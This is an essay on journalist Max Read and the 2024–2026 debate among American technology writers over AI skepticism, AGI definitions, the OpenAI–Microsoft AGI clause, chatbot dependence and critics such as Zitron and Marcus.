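# Max Read among the critics of AI hype

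## Max Read and the dispute over AI skepticism

Max Read is an American journalist and screenwriter. He writes Read Max, a newsletter about technology, politics and internet culture, and lives largely on payments from its readers. He calls himself an AI skeptic, but he uses AI tools, thinks they have become much more reliable since 2022, and is often annoyed by people who dismiss them entirely. In March 2025 he joined a three-month-old dispute among American technology writers over whether AI skeptics saw the industry clearly or refused to look at it.

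Read made his name at Gawker, the New York news and gossip site, and was its editor-in-chief until July 2015. CNN (2015) reported that he and Tommy Craggs, the parent company's executive editor, resigned in protest after business managers voted to take down a story about a media executive's private life. By November he was editing a temporary blog on internet culture for New York magazine, according to Adweek's *RD Recap*. He later ran Select All, the magazine's technology site, which has since closed. In *Welcome to Read Max* he says he writes about the odd ways the internet affects how people think, feel and organize.

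The newsletter began on October 18, 2021, as a stopgap. Read recalled in *Four years of Read Max on Substack* that he had quit a good job the year before to try Hollywood, and that the plan collapsed around the time his child was born. He wrote in *How to Substack* that he meant to try the newsletter for a year while he looked for freelance and screenwriting work. By his own count in *A year of Read Max*, he ended that year with 13,185 subscribers, including 926 paying ones who brought in about $50,000 a year after fees. By the fourth anniversary, he called his finances very stable. On May 13, 2026, Read announced that he was moving from Substack to Patreon, another service through which readers pay writers directly. His last posts on Substack included an item on AI in education and a re-run of an essay arguing that people prefer AI art because they prefer bad art.

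### What an AI skeptic doubts

An AI skeptic is someone who doubts one or more of the industry's claims. Most of these claims concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* explains that they do this by calculating which word is likely to come next, given the text so far. Other claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at almost any mental task, though there is no agreed test for it. "AI hype" means claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence, often made by people who gain from them.

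Skeptics may doubt that AI does what its makers claim, that anyone will make money from it, or that it will be good for work and society. Read drew roughly these distinctions in CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview for the Columbia Journalism Review. He said some journalists think the systems can't do what the companies promise, while others find the systems impressive but the business hopeless. He distinguished both groups from the artists, writers and programmers who fear for their living. He pointed to Brian Merchant for these workers' case. Merchant is a journalist who has written a book about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

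An illustrator who works on commission may believe that image generators work very well and that their makers will get rich from them. She is afraid because she believes both, since a machine that drew badly or a company that went bust would not take her customers. She doubts only that the effects will be good. Each improvement in the software gives her more reason to doubt this, so a columnist who answers her by pointing to better models does not address her worry.

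Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, holds a milder version of this position. She finds the tools handy for some tasks, much like an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern, but objects to the false promises and abusive labor practices that come with them. She also thinks critics weaken their case when they dismiss the tools outright, because readers who have found the tools useful stop believing the critics.

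Read has a personal stake in the question of livelihoods. In 2024 he wrote an article for New York magazine about slop, the cheap AI-generated text, images and video that people make in bulk for online feeds. The magazine's owner, Vox Media, had a deal to license articles to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Read asked Vox to leave his out. He told CJR that Vox's lawyers refused and would not tell him how OpenAI would use his work. He signed because he needed the money. He roughly estimated that the article was worth between five and fifty dollars to OpenAI.

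### "Fake and sucks"

In December 2024, Casey Newton treated different doubts about AI as a single position in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. Newton also hosts the podcast Hard Fork with Kevin Roose of the New York Times. After a conference in Berkeley, he was struck by how much people who build or study AI for a living differed from the outside critics who post about it. He wrote that the critics think AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders think it is "real and dangerous", and he sided with the insiders.

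He used "real" to mean both that AI was a genuine innovation and that it would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. His evidence was that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year, and that AI had done several surprising things in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. The user numbers are good evidence that people find the product useful but weaker evidence of profit, since a company can lose money on a popular service. The planned spending shows only what investors expect.

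Newton also described the view he was attacking, which holds that LLMs only predict and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent. On this view, making them bigger brings shrinking returns and their limits are permanent, so the industry will probably never earn back its investment. Newton associated this view with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, and made a fair point against it. Marcus had published problems that OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 then got them right. Newton thought critics of this sort focused on the systems' worst results while engineers kept improving what the systems could do at their best.

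Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. GPT-4's success with his old problems did not impress him, because the published examples had presumably entered the training data by then, and a model can solve those examples yet still make the same kind of mistake on others. This point is sound, but Marcus asserted that the general weaknesses remained without offering new tests. He also suspected that several of the successes Newton listed came from special-purpose systems. If so, they did not belong on the list, since Newton had told his readers that by "AI" he meant generative AI and the LLMs behind it.

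The division into two camps was the weakest part of Newton's column, and Marcus did better on this point. A system can be both overrated and dangerous, because a program that can't tell true from false is still useful to a propagandist. Marcus saw no contradiction in believing that LLMs won't reach AGI through scaling alone, that the business model is doubtful, and that the tools are already powerful enough to do harm. Someone who holds all three views fits neither of Newton's camps. Newton himself conceded in the column that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake.

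In *The phony comforts of useful idiots* (2024), Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes The Tech Bubble, complained that Newton treated any attempt to understand OpenAI's finances with suspicion and relied on stories about consumer behavior instead. Ongweso argued that a journalist should ask why a company offers a product, whether the company has a business model, and how the product fits it. He thought the same habit would lead Newton to overlook deepfakes, insurance software and assassination drones as long as enough people were using chatbots.

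Dave Karpf, an academic who generally admires Newton's reporting, then joined the dispute with *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, which described two ways for a technology to go wrong. It can work as intended and do damage because so many people use it, or institutions can come to depend on it even though it doesn't work properly. His example was ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that police departments bought to locate gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times covered the debate over surveillance on the premise that the system worked. In 2024 the paper reported an audit that found it wasted New York officers' time. By then, according to Karpf, police departments had spent millions, failed to solve crimes and harassed a lot of Black people. Karpf therefore treated doubt about whether AI works as a reason for alarm, whereas Newton had treated it as a source of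 comfort.

Karpf also agreed with Newton that GPT-4 was far better than GPT-2, and he understood why skeptics who wouldn't admit it were hard to take seriously. But enthusiasts had made wrong predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, urged hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf's rule was to be less forgiving of a wrong prediction the more powerful its source, since a forecast from the head of a large company also serves to raise money. He thought Marcus was right about the limits of scaling, the idea that bigger models keep getting better, because GPT-5 was late and OpenAI was now promoting a different kind of model, o1. That seems generous to Marcus, since Newton had cited o1 as a sign of progress. Both could be right, because the gains from scaling could be running out while the systems went on improving.

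Newton published a follow-up in which, by Karpf's account, he stood by his two camps. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, gave the most patient answer. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism*, Riley (2024) sorted the skeptics into groups, from cognitive scientists to teachers to novelists. He asked of nearly every group whether its members believed that AI is fake or sucks, and almost always answered no. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley had placed among the "technical" skeptics, counted at least nine groups and thought the label fitted him.

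Riley answered "kind of" for one group, which he called the neo-Luddite wing: Merchant, the writer Ed Zitron, and Amy Castor and David Gerard of the site Pivot to AI. When he pressed Newton on the social network Bluesky to name any AI skeptics besides Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and Pivot to AI, both from this wing. So the view Newton attacked, or something close to it, did exist, but he had attributed it to the wrong man and then to a whole movement.

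### From the left's inattention to AGI

Newton had accused critics of misjudging AI, whereas the election forecaster Nate Silver complained mainly that politicians weren't paying attention to it. His column "It's time to come to grips with AI", which *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* dates to January 27, 2025, described the political left as "totally out to lunch" on the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had each tweeted about AI once, Sanders in passing and Ocasio-Cortez about deepfakes. Silver heard mostly smug dismissal from left-wing intellectuals. Counting tweets is a reasonable, if crude, way to measure politicians' attention, but it can't settle whether the intellectuals were wrong.

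Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, for a New York Times piece headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", which the AI Now Institute dates to March 4. Klein said that person after person, from AI companies and from government, had been telling him AGI was about to arrive, and he expected it in two or three years. Buchanan defined AGI as a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. According to Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. Klein urged anyone who had assumed AGI wasn't coming to think again, and admitted that he didn't know what preparing for it would mean.

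Besides his sources, Klein had one piece of evidence of his own, a paper on the American constitutional system and polarized parties that he had requested from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He judged it at least as good as the median of what his own teams could produce in days. This is evidence about research work, but it falls far short of showing that AI can do almost any cognitive task. Klein relied on insiders for his view of when AGI would arrive. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that the industry has an interest in making people believe AGI is near, and that Klein and Buchanan had discussed policy for a world with AGI while hardly considering that it might not arrive on time.

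Roose tweeted about Klein's argument the same week, mentioning a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". Shortly afterward, he wrote in a column that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". According to CJR's summary, he thought journalists, institutions and the public were all underestimating it.

By this point each side believed it was outnumbered. Roose had described a social penalty. Marcus said that Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had ridiculed him and that their followers had sent him hate mail. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* described severe damage to some skeptics' careers. Both sides were probably describing their own surroundings correctly. Hostility to AI was common on Bluesky, while the best-known technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were, as Read told CJR, "unquestionably non-skeptics".

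### Read asks who is being answered

Read published "The A.I. backlash backlash" in the week of Klein's interview. Roose's tweet prompted him to write it; the column had not yet appeared. He saw Newton, Silver and Klein as part of a third shift in mood since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, after excitement and then hostility. Their shared position, as he put it, was roughly that AI is powerful and useful, and that even people who hate it should take it seriously because so much money is going into it.

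Read concluded that the columnists were answering a dismissive mood on social media far more than the rigorous critics, for whom he sent his readers to Riley's list. Newton named Marcus and then partly took it back, Silver seemed to be responding to two tweets by the journalists Noah Kulwin and Ken Klippenstein, and Klein named nobody. Correcting that mood doesn't answer Karpf on broken tools or Ongweso on OpenAI's accounts, though the mood is a fair subject for a column, particularly if it keeps people from noticing something important.

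Even the phrase "AI is fake" was less clear than the columnists took it to be. A technology worker and self-identified Luddite commented under Read's essay that it referred to the industry's finances, which the commenter thought rested on magical thinking about AGI. The commenter accepted that the technology itself was real, and had recently asked an LLM what to wear to an event and found the answer handy, though not worth paying for.

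Read saw more than thin skin in the columnists' reaction. He was seeing more pushback against the fiercest critics from people who were otherwise hard on the technology industry. He thought this was because the models had become more dependable, many now gave sources that a user could check, and more people with no stake in the industry had found uses for them. He used AI to make and clean up audio transcriptions and to find words on the tip of his tongue, though he admitted that he and others might be fooling themselves about the time they saved. Still, the smug, blanket dismissal he saw on Bluesky often annoyed him, and he thought critics do better when they are curious about what they criticize. He did object to the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he thought had no specific meaning and wished journalists would stop using.

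## What Read argues about AGI, hype and ordinary technology

Read objected to the term "AGI" first because there is no test for it. He thought Buchanan's definition was circular, because "cognitive task" is no clearer than "intelligence". He also doubted that anyone could write a better one, since what people count as intelligent shifts with science, culture and politics. People also use the term for different events. Someone who announces that AGI is coming soon might mean that engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence, that software will take over office jobs, or just that AI companies will stop losing money.

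Read is right that there is no agreed test for AGI, but someone could write one. Driving examiners test drivers without a theory of good driving. AI researchers could agree on a long list of tasks and apply the term AGI to the first system that passes, and the test would be useful even if philosophers found it crude. They haven't done so, which is enough to support Read's practical complaint.

Read objected more to the idea that AGI will arrive on a particular day than to the vagueness of the term. Talk of AGI, he wrote, turns a process already under way into "a kind of eschatological product announcement", a day that people can only prepare for and after which they lose control. He told CJR that people picture Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, when they should be watching what AI is already doing in business and politics. On a practical level, he also worried that while Facebook needed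 ordinary users to sign up, the promise of AI appeals to bosses who hope to cut labor costs. A small number of people will decide whether AI replaces workers, and Read thought journalists still had some influence over them.

Read also thought that AI companies profit from the term "AGI" because investors more readily fund a technology that seems about to transform the economy. OpenAI had another reason to like the term, because its contract with Microsoft let it end the partnership once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI.

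### The hundred-billion-dollar definition

That contract was Read's best example. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows its wording over the years. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too loose for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had instead agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to decide when that was.

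The clause didn't last. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Then, on April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison took the new wording to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported outright that it was.

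This history supports Read's point that there is no test for AGI. Two companies with strong reasons to define AGI tried a profit figure, then handed the question to a panel, and then apparently gave up. An accountant could have checked the profit figure, but it measured earning power, so a limited program that every office had to buy might have passed and a highly capable one that nobody would pay for would have failed.

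It gives less support to Read's claim that journalists who used the term "AGI" were doing Sam Altman a favor. A columnist's loose use of the term could hardly have satisfied a $100 billion profit test, and from October 2025 OpenAI could not make a declaration of AGI binding on its own. Since April 2026, its payments to Microsoft have not depended on such a declaration. Excitement still helps a company raise money, but it did the same for railways, which were a real technology.

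Roose had an answer to the whole complaint in the column that Read discussed a week after his first essay. Roose predicted that people would argue over whether a newly announced system was "real" AGI, and that the argument mostly wouldn't matter, because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence whatever anyone called it. This is a serious objection, because a vague word can still describe a real change, just as men go bald even though nobody can say which lost hair makes them bald.

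Read called this a sleight of hand. Roose had first treated AGI as a product that someone could announce, then as a metaphor for a transition. Read thought the transition had already begun, so he saw no use for a threshold that always lay two, three or five years off. He agreed with Roose about the change and disputed only the name, but the name matters once people start giving dates. Klein expected AGI within two or three years of March 2025. Nearly two years later, the models are far stronger, but there is still no way to tell whether his forecast is on course.

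Read's argument is about language and is not evidence of how fast AI will improve. He told CJR that a journalist could drop "AGI" without claiming that AI doesn't work or will never make money. By the same reasoning, dropping the word doesn't rule out a sudden leap. He preferred to compare LLMs to the printing press, a comparison he took from an article by Henry Farrell and several coauthors. On this view, an LLM is a new way of storing and compressing human knowledge so that people can query it. It could still be the biggest current story, but as a successor to print or the internet.

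### "Normal" as an insult

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, had a more developed theory of this kind. In an April 2025 essay, they called AI a "normal technology", a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They later restated the idea in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as a claim about cause and effect. A laboratory improves a model, somebody builds a product on it, users learn what it is good for, and then organizations and laws adapt. The later steps depend mostly on people and institutions, so a better model does little to speed them up. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

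They don't consider themselves AI skeptics. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects on jobs to be near the high end of what economists predict. They call AI "normal" in the sense that its benefits and harms arrive when people use it, which leaves many chances to intervene. As evidence of slow uptake, they pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

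In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read was persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and in August 2025 he thought events were proving them right. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which was a decent upgrade, though some people had expected AGI or a big step toward it. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone whom the release had nudged toward their view might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the models improve quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough bears on whether they are right.

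The more original part of Read's essay is the point he makes with "(derogatory)" in its title. Writers online add the label to a word to show that they mean it as an insult, and Read meant that chatbots are normal by the standards of Silicon Valley. He borrowed the writer Kelly Hayes's idea that OpenAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, both work by fostering dependence. Meta wants people's time so that it can sell their attention to advertisers, while OpenAI wants their subscriptions, so both make money from customers who can't stop.

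Read's main example was GPT-4o, an older and more flattering model that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT without warning when it released GPT-5. Some users grieved. One wrote on Reddit that 4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes. The moderators of a forum for people with AI partners posted an emergency notice. OpenAI soon brought the model back. Read thought the reaction resembled the outcry after a Facebook redesign, except that these users were far more attached to what they had lost.

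The episode proves somewhat less than Read wanted. Forums like these attract the most attached users, so their posts can't show how common the attachment is. OpenAI had also made its new model less warm, which would be odd if the company wanted dependence above all. Its retreat fits Read's account better, because OpenAI restored what the attached users were asking for. The company claimed to care less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for, and it added reminders to take breaks. Read noted that TikTok and Instagram had offered similar reminders for years.

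Meta gave Read stronger evidence. Reuters had published excerpts from internal rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. The rules did forbid the bots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable, and Meta said it was revising the rules. The continuity is hard to deny here, because the same company runs both the older platforms and the new chatbots. But the rules show how much harm Meta would tolerate, not that it set out to make anyone dependent. Mark Zuckerberg's remark that the average person wants meaningfully more friends comes closer to showing a motive.

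A commenter on the essay objected that Read was describing chatbots and feeds, which are only some of the things people can build with an LLM. The commenter expected the technology to matter more inside other software, without a chatbot. The objection limits Read's argument, since a program that writes code for an accounting department has little in common with Facebook.

Another difficulty is that a familiar business can sell a product with new effects. A social feed at least shows a lonely person other people, while a chatbot can take their place. Read acknowledged that chatbots might turn out to be worse for people than social media. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI companions, and the delusions some users develop with chatbots, had surprised most observers. Fewer people should have been surprised if chatbots were simply another version of Facebook.

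### Text that costs nothing

In spring 2026 Read made a similar argument about writing. The publisher Hachette had canceled a novel, *Shy Girl*, on suspicion that AI had written some of it. The New York Times had dropped a freelancer whose AI-assisted book review contained elements of a review in the Guardian. An editor at Fortune had written more than 600 stories since July, many with help from AI, and AI-assisted stories brought in nearly a fifth of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of 2025.

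In *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?*, Read found the spread of AI writing familiar after 17 years in digital media. Reviewers plagiarized and bloggers churned out posts at inhuman speed before chatbots existed. Alex Heath, a technology reporter who has an AI agent write his first drafts, had in effect rebuilt the old newspaper rewrite desk, where reporters phoned in facts and someone else wrote the story. Online publishing had long rewarded speed, volume and attention over quality. Read therefore called widespread AI text "inevitable" in the sense that fake-news pages on Facebook were inevitable. People could oppose it, but it followed from the existing system.

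He had already explained the blandness of AI prose in much the same way. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, Read drew on an essay by Nathan Lambert, who argued that companies don't train models to write really well because there is too little money in it. Read added that the short items at the front of magazines were smooth and forgettable for the same reason. If the feeds reward slop, a rule about AI alone will leave that reward in place.

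"Thanks, I hate it," one reader replied. The reader agreed that incentives were at the root of the problem, but thought that endless text at no extra cost was "far from a non-event", and certainly not a continuation of what came before. To see why, suppose a website owner pays writers $10 a post and earns money from advertisements. He will stop ordering posts once he expects the next one to bring in only $9. If software then cuts the cost to a fraction of a cent, almost any post is worth publishing. The owner is no greedier than before, but cost no longer limits how much he publishes.

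So Read can be right about the motive and still miss how much the volume will change. The reply applies best to text that nobody checks. Heath says he spends 30 to 40 percent less time writing, which is a good saving for a working reporter, but he still spends up to half an hour revising with his agent and writes some parts himself.

### Smaller swings

In *A.I.'s pandemic moment* (February 2026), Read turned from the technology to people's moods about it. He saw one long hype cycle since 2022 with several smaller ones inside it. Enthusiasm for Deep Research in spring 2025 had faded by late summer, when GPT-5 disappointed people. Now excitement over Claude Code and Claude Cowork was near another peak. Both are AI agents from Anthropic, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Read had one build a tool for his weekly roundups and was impressed, though he thought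 it would save him only about ten minutes a week. He called these the first widely noticed LLM apps whose most obvious use wasn't making slop.

At the peak of the hype, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a viral essay comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic shut offices and schools. It drew 75 million views on X, by the platform's count. Read thought little of the essay but saw something encouraging in the comparison, since the world after the pandemic was worse but still recognizable. He inferred that opinion was converging, with fewer people talking of a singularity and fewer dismissing AI as a scam like NFTs, the digital collectibles of the last crypto boom. He expected a rough consensus that AI was "transformative but not apocalyptic".

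A popular metaphor is weak evidence for that, and Shumer's wasn't even moderate. He wrote that what was coming was "much, much bigger than Covid". Apocalyptic views didn't fade away either. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) describes being asked about human extinction, by September, by people who seldom discuss AI. Read was more convincing when he suggested that AI might resemble deindustrialization or the internet, slow changes whose social and political effects didn't show up in the headline economic figures. He called this a suspicion, and it will take years to test.

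### The record since March 2025

In March 2025, Read wrote that evidence was growing that progress in AI's abilities was slowing. That claim has already failed. By November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that compares the abilities of AI models, was reporting record scores.

By then AI had also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Read had warned that the length and confident tone of Deep Research's reports made it easy to imagine rapid progress. That was a fair warning about the reports, but it doesn't apply to a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on its tone.

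Read had changed his position well before then. In February 2026 he wrote that AI had advanced by "basically any metric", including speed, accuracy and reliability, and that it now had a much greater claim to the idea of AGI. He didn't mention his remark about slowing, although he quoted two paragraphs from the essay that contained it. The same record weakens his use of GPT-5 as proof that AI was normal, and makes him look too quick to dismiss industry insiders, who he thought had little credibility about timelines. Nobody can judge their AGI forecasts without a test for AGI, but they were closer than he was about the direction of progress.

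Read's argument holds up better on adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor's holds up better still. In late 2026 businesses were still adopting AI gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in AI as Normal Technology that user counts can mislead. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included having it transcribe their dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. AI's capabilities have advanced quickly while adoption has been slow, much as the two Princeton authors expected.

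Their theory has to allow for mathematics as an exception. A proof needs no customers, retraining or new laws, and it counts as soon as someone has checked it, so a better model produces results almost at once. Most work isn't like that, and neither Read's case against the word "AGI" nor his account of dependence relies on slow progress.

Read predicted that excitement about agents would probably bottom out in late 2026 or early 2027, as their practical limits became clear and people got used to them. That forecast is still open. Slow adoption could contribute to that disappointment, and record scores could delay it. But Read never said how he would measure excitement, so even in the spring it may be hard to tell whether he was right, which is much the same problem he has with AGI.

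## How Read differs from Zitron, Marcus, Merchant, and Bender and Hanna

In the February 2026 essay that predicted a fall in excitement about agents, Read also criticized his fellow skeptics. He wrote that the most committed people on both sides were waiting for a moment that would prove them right. Enthusiasts were waiting for the singularity, when AI would improve beyond human control, and skeptics for a total market crash or a moment like the one in "The Emperor's New Clothes" when a child says the emperor is naked and everyone has to admit it. Read had always hated both ideas. He pointed out that deindustrialization and the internet changed the world without a day when people had to go back through their old posts and apologize "to their betters".

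He didn't name the skeptics he had in mind. Among the best-known critics of AI, Ed Zitron fits the description most closely.

### Zitron on the money

Zitron runs a small public relations firm and writes Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. Tommy Craggs, who had resigned from Gawker's parent company alongside Read, wrote the profile. Zitron makes a financial claim, that AI companies are spending far more than they can ever earn, and a technical one, that the models have little left to gain. Either claim could be true without the other. Many people who invested in the internet in the 1990s lost their money, for example, even though it became as important as they had hoped.

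In *Exit Liquidity* (2026), Zitron based the financial case on charts by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok found no payoff from AI for American companies outside the technology sector. Profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at the seven giant technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. Zitron added that the seven companies' return on invested capital was falling. He also wrote that Anthropic was about to go public with more than $430 billion in obligations it could not cancel.

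Zitron expected people to reply that companies haven't finished installing AI, and he dismissed this as constantly changing the rules. He is right that this kind of excuse could be used forever. But Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in April 2025, well before Slok drew these charts, that the payoff would be slow. Flat margins also don't prove that AI does nothing. If two rival accounting firms both use it to finish audits in half the time, and both cut their prices to keep their clients, the clients get the savings and neither firm's margin changes.

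People much less heated than Zitron share his financial worry. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said "It's already a bubble" in the week of Anthropic's share sale, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*. Some business customers had capped their spending on AI after seeing the bills. Yet by December 4, according to Fortune, Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price. Zitron's financial claim is still open, since prices rise in every bubble until it bursts.

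One of Zitron's figures is harder to defend. He told Vanity Fair that without the "insane financialization", LLMs are probably a $30-billion-a-year industry, according to Nick Heer in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* In spring 2026, OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month, and Zitron put Anthropic's reported revenue at $2.3 billion a month or more. Together, that is over $50 billion a year. His estimate can only be right if much of this revenue is false or won't last.

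Zitron suspects both. In *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper compared his older columns with his newer ones. In 2024 he quoted companies that saw no benefit from AI, and argued that its makers would run out of money unless the models improved a great deal, which Piper found plausible at the time. By 2026 he was writing much more about fraud. He bet that OpenAI counted free usage as sales, while admitting that he had no proof. Piper took the change as an admission that he could no longer make the economic case. This reading goes too far, because *Exit Liquidity* returned to margins and debts later the same year.

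Piper was more convincing when she showed that Zitron's complaints undercut one another. He says that AI companies are building too many data centers and also that many of them aren't getting built. If construction is behind schedule, the companies will have less unsold capacity. He also pointed to users on a $200-a-month plan who used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week. But a company can lose money on its heaviest users and still make a profit, as an all-you-can-eat restaurant can.

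Piper preferred an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. A skeptic could build a good case on that without accusing anyone of fraud. Her own experience is weaker evidence. She pays $100 a month for Claude and finds it worth more than that, which shows that the product is useful but not that Anthropic can supply it for $100.

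### Zitron on the models

In summer 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", but the models have improved enormously since. In *I Will Never Respect A Website*, he argued that nobody can trust what LLMs produce because they will always hallucinate, meaning that they will sometimes present false statements as fact. The premise may be true, but the conclusion is wrong wherever mistakes are easy to catch. A programmer, for example, can run the code a model writes and send it back with the error messages until it passes every test, so fewer of the model's mistakes reach the user.

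The programmer Dan Luu had described that method in 2024. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), he checked how Zitron's forecasts had turned out. Luu had seen a list of failures on Reddit but worried that its author had picked them unfairly, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without steering it toward right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He left out predictions that nobody could test or that were almost bound to come true. For example, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which the Reddit list counted as a failure. Luu pointed out that OpenAI did raise the money, but he gave Zitron no credit because a company with such losses had no other option.

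Luu found that the other predictions had generally failed and that their reasoning was poor. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Those figures refute his account of desperate companies, though they don't show that AI is profitable. Zitron also thought Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one.

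ChatGPT's list was not a random sample. Luu plainly can't stand Zitron's writing, and he did the work after four hours' sleep. He expected his review to contain several errors and had already corrected one. But anyone can check the revenue and user figures. The review doesn't show whether a crash is coming, because most of the predictions Luu found from after November 2025 were untestable or not yet due. By then Zitron had decided that putting dates on his forecasts wasn't very useful.

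Zitron has answered this kind of criticism in general terms. According to Heer, when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, Zitron said he had learned a lot in two years. In *Premium* (2026), he complained that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point about the financial claim, since someone who warned about internet shares in 1998 was early and also right. But this doesn't excuse the technical claim, because even if the models stop improving in 2027, it will still be false that they had nothing left to gain in 2024.

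Read and Zitron both like to deflate the industry's language. Zitron insists that ChatGPT is a website and that an "agent" is just an app, and Read calls chatbots normal by Silicon Valley's standards. But they disagree about what the products can do, as their comments on Alex Heath's AI-written first drafts show. Read saw the practice as a new version of the newspaper rewrite desk. Zitron thought Heath's routine sounded like more work than ordinary writing and doubted that it saved any time, though he had no measurement to compare with Heath's own estimate. In *Revenge of The Business Idiot*, Zitron concedes that LLMs "as a tool" are not a grift, but he considers their uses tiny compared with the promises. Read found uses more easily. Though he has no real background in coding, he thought of a list of other things to make after Claude Code built his roundup tool.

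### Marcus and the missing rules

Gary Marcus doubts the models on narrower grounds. He thinks LLMs alone will never become reliable general intelligence, because they learn patterns in text and have no explicit facts or rules to check their answers against. He wants to combine them with programs that follow fixed logical rules. In his predictions for 2026, he said AGI would not arrive that year or the next.

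At the end of 2024 Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The wider argument over AGI still lacks an agreed list like this. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI now looks close to managing the proofs.

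Marcus's record is mixed. In March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a title that has aged badly. His main claim is easier to defend because it is about LLMs alone. When AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a separate program that follows strict logical rules checked every step, and Marcus could fairly call that the kind of combination he has long recommended. But the checker only accepts or rejects steps; it didn't come up with the proof. If Marcus credits every success to the rules and blames every failure on the LLM, no result could count against him.

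Marcus is one of the strongest supporters of regulation among the skeptics. In May 2023 he testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman and called for safety reviews, like those for new drugs, before companies release AI systems widely. This position follows from his doubts about the technology, because a regulator has more reason to inspect a product that fails unpredictably than one that always works.

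Read and Marcus both distrust the industry's AGI forecasts. But Marcus regards AGI as a real goal that the industry is pursuing by the wrong method, while Read would drop the term. Read also accepts that AI has become more reliable, whereas Marcus's main argument is that it is unreliable.

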